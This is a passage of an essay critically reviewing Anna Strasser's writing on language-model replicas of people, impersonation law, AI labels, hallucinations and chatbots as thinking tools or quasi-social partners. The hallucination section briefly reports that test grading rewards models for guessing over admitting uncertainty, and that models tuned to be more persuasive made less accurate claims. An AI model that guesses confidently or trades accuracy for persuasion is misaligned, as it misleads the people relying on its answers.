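Of Strasser's examples, only the fake Klitschko call of June 2022 fooled anyone. It deceived Franziska Giffey, then mayor of Berlin. Strasser presents the call as a deep fake, but within days the German television programme *Kontraste* reported that the pictures matched a genuine interview Klitschko had given that spring, so the callers, who turned out to be two Russian comedians, had probably recut real footage. The deception apparently needed no AI-generated face, so Strasser has no example of a machine-made counterfeit of a real person deceiving anyone.

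Such a case followed within a year of her essay. In early 2024, Hong Kong police reported that an employee of a multinational company had paid out about 25 million US dollars after a video call with fake versions of several colleagues. The company was later identified as the engineering firm Arup.

Strasser writes that the creator and users of a model that counterfeits people "are guilty of a crime", then writes in the next sentence that there is no legal basis for prosecuting them. These claims can't both be true, since an act is a crime only if a law makes it one. She presumably means that creating or using such a model ought to be a crime. Even that claim is too broad, because it would make the developer of a general-purpose model a criminal whenever a customer used it to impersonate someone.

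Existing law also covered more than Strasser acknowledged. Posing as someone else to get money was fraud long before chatbots existed. Harmful online impersonation of a real person has been a crime in California since 2011, and since 2019 the state has banned undisclosed bots that mislead people to sell them something or influence their vote. Most places, however, had no general requirement to disclose that a machine is speaking.

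### Replicas as extensions of a person

Two years later, Strasser was less sure that "counterfeit" fully described a replica of a person. She and Jurgis Karpus ask whether a replica could instead be an extension of the person it imitates. They start from the British philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that what matters in survival is psychological connection, meaning the memories, beliefs, desires and character traits that carry over from one time to another.

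Parfit imagined a traveller whose body a machine scans and destroys, while a second machine builds an exact copy elsewhere. He thought this about as good as ordinary survival. If the machines made mistakes, a traveller who arrived with a different favourite ice cream would surely be the same person, and one who arrived with an entirely different character would not, but there is no exact point between these cases at which one person becomes another. Karpus and Strasser conclude that a person's continued existence is a matter of degree. They use the term "sliver" of personhood for a small part of what makes someone who they are.

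They then consider a "zombie" replica, which acts on a great deal of information about someone's beliefs and tastes but experiences nothing. Its status depends on whether psychological connection requires consciousness, which they leave open. If consciousness isn't required, the replica carries at least a sliver of the person. If it is, nothing of the person continues in the replica, but the replica can still pass slivers on to people who talk to it and come to share the person's beliefs. A book can do this too, but its author chooses every word, whereas a replica generates its own words and so partly interprets the person it imitates.

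Karpus and Strasser admit that this may sound "bonkers". If books can carry parts of their authors into readers, one might have to say that parts of Jesus live on in his followers. They allow that a critic could take this to refute their starting point, or could require that a person be able to form beliefs independently, which would rule out most replicas. They could also accept the conclusion but insist that a sliver of a person is far too little to count as that person.

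The extension view and the counterfeit view are compatible, because a replica can be both an extension of a person and a counterfeit. Even if DigiDan had been largely an extension of Dennett, anyone who published its answers under his name would have been passing off a counterfeit. It is also doubtful how far DigiDan extended him. Karpus and Strasser say that one person extends into another only if the second adopts the first's beliefs, and merely influencing someone is not enough. One of DigiDan's answers compared treating animals humanely to treating a stone well, and the Dennett experts rated it as almost entirely unlike him. Dennett's writings influenced that answer, but if the same condition applies to replicas, the answer was not an extension of him.

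This complicates their proposal that a replica should disclose both that it is artificial and how strongly it is connected to the original person. The connection can vary from one answer to the next, and they concede that its strength will be hard to determine.

Karpus and Strasser's view has a worrying consequence for responsibility. If a replica is partly me, I may have a claim to what it produces but also share the blame for it. That seems reasonable for people who agreed to be replicated. For those who didn't, it would mean that the better the imitation, the more the victim is to blame. They call this "rather repugnant" and leave the matter for later work. The counterfeit view avoids this problem, because the forger is to blame however good the forgery is.

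### Labelling laws and rights over replicas

Strasser pointed to the EU's draft AI Act as a step towards compulsory labels, and the EU adopted the Act in 2024. Under Article 50, developers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated text, images, sound and video in a way that software can recognise. Those who use AI professionally must disclose deep fakes and label generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

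Under the Act as adopted, these duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply with the duty to mark output.

Article 50 covers less than Strasser asked for. People who use AI for personal purposes have no duty to disclose it, so a student can still hand in an unlabelled essay without breaking this law. The Act's definition of a deep fake includes images, sound and video but not text, so written answers in the style of a philosopher don't count. Even text on matters of public interest needs no label if a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. In such cases the EU, like the journals, settles for knowing who is responsible for the text. China's rules, in force since September 2025, go further in one respect by requiring visible labels on many kinds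 of generated content, including text, as well as hidden labels in the file data.

The United States has no general federal law against AI impersonating people. In *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, Marcus argued in 2026 that the ban Dennett had called for three years earlier was now urgent. Some states have passed their own laws, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which requires consent for cloning a person's voice.

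The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, would give people rights over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. The law professor Jennifer Rothman objects that such rights can end up with someone else. In the Penn Gazette's *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?*, she warns that two draft bills would let a company own or control another person's name, voice and likeness "forever and in any context". The article reports that she still found some of the most "chilling" implications in a revised draft of the NO FAKES Act. Dennett had a veto over DigiDan's published answers for as long as he lived. Under the drafts Rothman criticised, a performer could have permanently signed away such a veto.

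## False statements, misplaced trust and language models as thinking tools

Readers can learn from a label or an editor's signature who is responsible for a text, but not whether it is true. Strasser's second premise is that much machine-written text is not true and that the models cannot reliably check it. She lists invented references and dates, failures at logical problems, and the lack of any information about events after 2021 in the early 2023 version of ChatGPT.

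### Four answers to one question

Strasser's own project provides a better example than any in the essay. In 2022, she and her colleagues asked a pilot version of their Dennett replica four times what Dennett would say about whether AI could ever have phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience.

| Answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Probably yes | Consciousness has layers, and a suitable robot might have some of them |
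| 2 | Yes, with doubts | Dennett is "not entirely comfortable" with the idea |
| 3 | No | There is no such thing as phenomenology |
| 4 | Probably no | None, only a remark that the robots in his book may still be conscious |

Dennett thought that a machine could in principle be conscious, but that "phenomenal consciousness" was a misleading concept, even for humans. None of the four answers includes both claims. A student who asked only once would have received either a yes or a no, and the two were equally fluent.

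Asking several times exposes the problem, and Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a test in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Their software collects several answers to one question, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Four answers that agree give an entropy of 0. The replica's split of two against two gives 1, the highest value possible with two groups. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. This is a partial check of the kind Strasser found missing, but it doesn't catch a mistake that a model makes every time. If all four answers had been a plain "no", the entropy would have been 0 even though the answers left out Dennett's view.

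DigiDan, the version in the experiment, also produced some answers that were nothing like Dennett's. According to *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, the experts gave two of them an average of only 1.20 out of 5. The first described consciousness as "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe". The second was the one that compared animals with stones, and it also claimed that chimpanzees very probably cannot suffer. Ordinary participants, who rated how much an answer resembled a real philosopher's, gave the second answer 2.18 and the first 3.59, which is higher than the 3.11 they gave Dennett's own answers on average.

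This is good evidence for Strasser's warning about overreliance, because only readers who already knew Dennett could see what was wrong, and even they missed some errors. One of the 25 experts picked an answer in which "Dennett" said that his book *Freedom Evolves*, published in 2003, would appear next year.

### Errors since 2023

These examples come from a model that OpenAI first released in 2020. Shanahan (2025), who works on AI at Imperial College London, describes the tendency to fabricate information as a weakness of early models that is becoming less pronounced.

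Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace part of the remaining problem to how developers grade models. On most tests, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model therefore gains by guessing even when it has only a 10 per cent chance of being right. The researchers propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold the examiner chooses. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

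p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

A language model can make far fewer false statements if it abstains more often. OpenAI reports that its model o4-mini answered almost all of a set of hard factual questions, getting 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52 per cent of the questions and got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. It gave slightly fewer correct answers, but only about a third as many false ones. This counts against Strasser's later view that invention is simply a feature of the architecture.

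Many chatbots can now search the web, with mixed results. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, a major inaccuracy in 20 per cent, and serious sourcing problems in 31 per cent, for instance a cited source that did not support the claim. A reader who follows Strasser's advice to check an answer would therefore often start from a bad reference.

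### Misinformation, persuasion and labels

Strasser's main example of machine-made nonsense is Galactica. Critics complained that its papers sounded vaguely plausible but made no sense. Galactica was taken offline, and Strasser wrongly expected the same to happen soon to Bing's ChatGPT-style search. Microsoft instead responded to its chatbot's erratic early behaviour by limiting conversations, at first to five turns. Strasser's mistake was to assume that embarrassing errors would force a company to withdraw a product. Plausible nonsense defeats the purpose of a scientific paper, but people will apparently tolerate quite a few mistakes in a search assistant that saves them time.

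She also feared that models would flood the internet with easily produced falsehoods. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, object that falsehoods were already plentiful and that their reach depends mostly on how many people want to read them. On this view, a tenfold increase in supply might change little. The objection is weaker for conversations, where a model can tailor its arguments to one person and answer their doubts.

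In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss politics with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions about 40 per cent more than a short written message from the same model. The training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate.

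Strasser hoped that labels would help limit misinformation. Gallegos and colleagues tested such labels in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the text, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. The label made no significant difference, although more than nine in ten participants believed it.

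In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi found that readers trusted headlines less when they were labelled as AI-generated, but the effect was only a third as large as that of labelling them "false". The AI label also lowered trust in true headlines. Such labels do little to protect readers from false texts, but they can still show who wrote a text, which was Strasser's other reason for wanting them.

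### The thinking tool

Strasser explains how a language model can serve as a thinking tool by comparing it to a program that composes music. As Dennett had suggested, a composer could have such a program generate many pieces, select the most promising, edit them slightly and present them as original work. A philosopher could likewise draw ideas from the best outputs of a model fine-tuned on their own writings, those of a favourite interlocutor or those of several authors combined.

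The randomness that made the pilot replica contradict itself is useful in a thinking tool. When Strasser and colleagues lowered the temperature setting to 0.4 and 0.25, they got less variety to choose from and more evasive answers, such as ones beginning "There is no easy answer to this question". Someone looking for ideas can put up with nine bad outputs for one good one if the bad ones are quick to spot, but a patient who needs one correct answer can't.

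In 2022, the researchers had only modest evidence that the method worked. Playing with the model had sometimes reminded them of relevant parts of Dennett's work. They advised users to check every output against the original texts.

Strasser says that users of the tool must be experts who can still validate its outputs, and that the model cannot replace reading the original works.

The experts in the Dennett experiment picked the wrong answer half the time, but this doesn't show that even experts fail the first condition, because the researchers had told them not to consult the books or notes that someone validating an output would use. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Qazi and colleagues, is a more direct test, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six cases with advice from a language model. Doctors who received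 sound advice scored 85 per cent on average. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73 per cent, although all of them had taken a course on using AI, so expertise evidently doesn't help much when experts don't stop to use it.

Experts may also lose the ability to check. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before the introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop, and the software wasn't a language model. Even so, the word "remain" in Strasser's condition deserves more attention than she gives it.

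People who start out with a chatbot may never become experts. In *A review essay on Generative AI for Academics*, a post on his blog, Carrigan quotes Milan Stürmer, who reviewed his book, on the difference between thinking with a model and using it as a substitute for thought. Stürmer suspects that this difference is much clearer to scholars who trained before language models spread. They learned to judge texts through the kind of reading and writing that the models may displace.

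Bastani and colleagues found something similar among nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17 per cent lower than them in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints designed by teachers avoided most of the harm, so the result depends on how the tool works as well as on who uses it.

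The closest evidence for Strasser's second condition comes from Melumad and Yun (2025), who compared learning from a language model's summaries with learning from ordinary web search. People who read the summaries gained shallower knowledge and later gave sparser, less original advice, even when the core facts were the same. Neither group read philosophy, but a replica that sums up an author makes it easy to take the same shortcut. Readers who took it would also be unable to recognise an answer like the one about the stone.

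### Proofs that software can check

In mathematics, users no longer have to validate results themselves. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which software accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. In 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Someone who cannot follow such a proof can still know that it is correct. An expert only has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, which is usually far less work than checking the proof.

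Strasser partly anticipated this. She points out that neural networks succeeded at chess and at finding faster ways to multiply matrices because clear criteria exist for judging the results. Conversation has no such criteria, and philosophy has nothing like Lean. Her first condition therefore still applies in her own field, though some mathematicians can now do without it.

Her second condition is harder to avoid. Mathematicians often want to understand why an answer is right, and solving the problem is only a proxy for that. A proof that nobody has read adds little to their understanding, even if its conclusion is certain. It can still serve as a thinking tool in Strasser's sense if mathematicians read it and find an unfamiliar construction they can study and build on.

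### Neither tool nor partner

Strasser says little in the essay about people who credit a model with understanding. She mentions Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's model LaMDA was sentient. She notes that most commentators disagreed with him, but that many use words such as "knowing" and "believing" for these systems. She leaves open how far that is justified.

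Whether people see a language model as a partner or a device matters for misplaced trust, because they trust the two differently. *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models* warns that people assign chatbots social roles the technology does not justify, which can lead to unwarranted trust and emotional manipulation. Shanahan observes that as models improve, even people who know how they work find it harder to resist the feeling of dealing with another mind. Rarer errors and a stronger sense of company both make people less likely to check a model's output.

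Strasser argues that a chatbot is neither a mere tool nor a social partner. In her earlier paper *From tools to social agents*, she set out minimal conditions under which a machine could take part in a joint action, such as carrying a table with someone. In *Quasi-Sociality*, Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023) apply the idea to language models and consider whether future models might be "junior participants" in such actions, as a small child is when helping an adult to cook.

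The main obstacle is a demanding theory of action, which Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, associate chiefly with Donald Davidson. On his view, people act intentionally only if their beliefs and desires give them a reason for what they do. These attitudes make sense only as part of a large network. For example, nobody can intend to pour coffee without believing that coffee is a liquid and that liquids can be poured. Machines lack such a network, so on this theory they never act. Strasser and Wilby reply that infants lack it too but clearly take part in joint activities, and that children acquire it gradually. They also reject John Searle's view that only biological creatures can have mental states, because there may be more than one way to realise agency.

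They then propose an "AI-stance" between two of Dennett's ways of explaining behaviour. Someone taking the design stance predicts that a thing will do what it was built to do, and so underestimates some machines. Someone taking the intentional stance ascribes beliefs and desires to these machines, and so overestimates them, because their rational behaviour breaks down outside the domain they were designed for. This argument suits a chess computer or a care robot better than a general-purpose chatbot, which has no such narrow domain.

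In her Göttingen talk *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, Strasser (2024) gave further reasons against both extremes. She argued that if machines are mere tools, nobody will be responsible for some harms, because people can excuse themselves on the grounds that they could not foresee what the machine would do, and a thing cannot be responsible. However, the law can make manufacturers liable for a product without treating the product as a partner. She also pointed out that psychologists use artificial partners in experiments on human social behaviour, which would be useless if interacting with machines had nothing in common with interacting with people. That is true, but it mainly shows that people respond socially to machines, as they also do to characters in a film.

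Treating machines as full social partners also has drawbacks. People might put machines' interests before those of human beings, and nobody knows how to hold a machine to account, since sending it to prison would be senseless. Strasser also told the audience, "I don't want to have conversations with LLMs."

She rejected the compromise of a third category because it would create two new borders, each with unclear cases. She instead proposed a scale that runs from mere tool use, through interactions with machines, animals and infants, to interactions between adults. But language models are hard to place on a single scale. They converse far better than infants but seem to fall short of them in feeling, so their position depends on which ability counts.

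Her book on the subject, *Inbetweenism*, came out in March 2026. The lecture series PhilTech Talks had announced it with a subtitle that called existing ethical positions "outdated". The published subtitle, *Why Our Concepts Reach Their Limits When It Comes to Generative AI*, is milder. According to the publisher's description, Strasser (2026) offers "a wide variety of categories" for the cases in between. Several categories could solve the problem with the single scale, provided they track different abilities, but they would also create more of the unclear borders she objected to in Göttingen.

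Critics have attacked the in-between view from both sides. Abumusab (2023), in *Can Large Language Models as Chatbots be Social Agents?*, argues that chatbots can count as social agents, not merely quasi-social ones. Franda and Sansò (2025), in *Artificial interactive systems as non-social agents*, accept that artificial systems act with a purpose but deny that they are even quasi-social. They argue that infants and animals can connect with others through emotions, which machines lack.

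This is a serious objection, because Strasser's case relies heavily on the comparison with infants. In the Göttingen talk, she allowed that in the most minimal joint action, only the human feels any commitment to the other party. An infant that cannot make commitments can still be pleased or upset by what an adult does. If a chatbot cannot be pleased or upset, she needs to explain why a person's commitment to it is more social than their attachment to an old car. The chatbot does reply, which may be enough for "quasi-social", but that is a much weaker similarity than the one between an infant and an adult.
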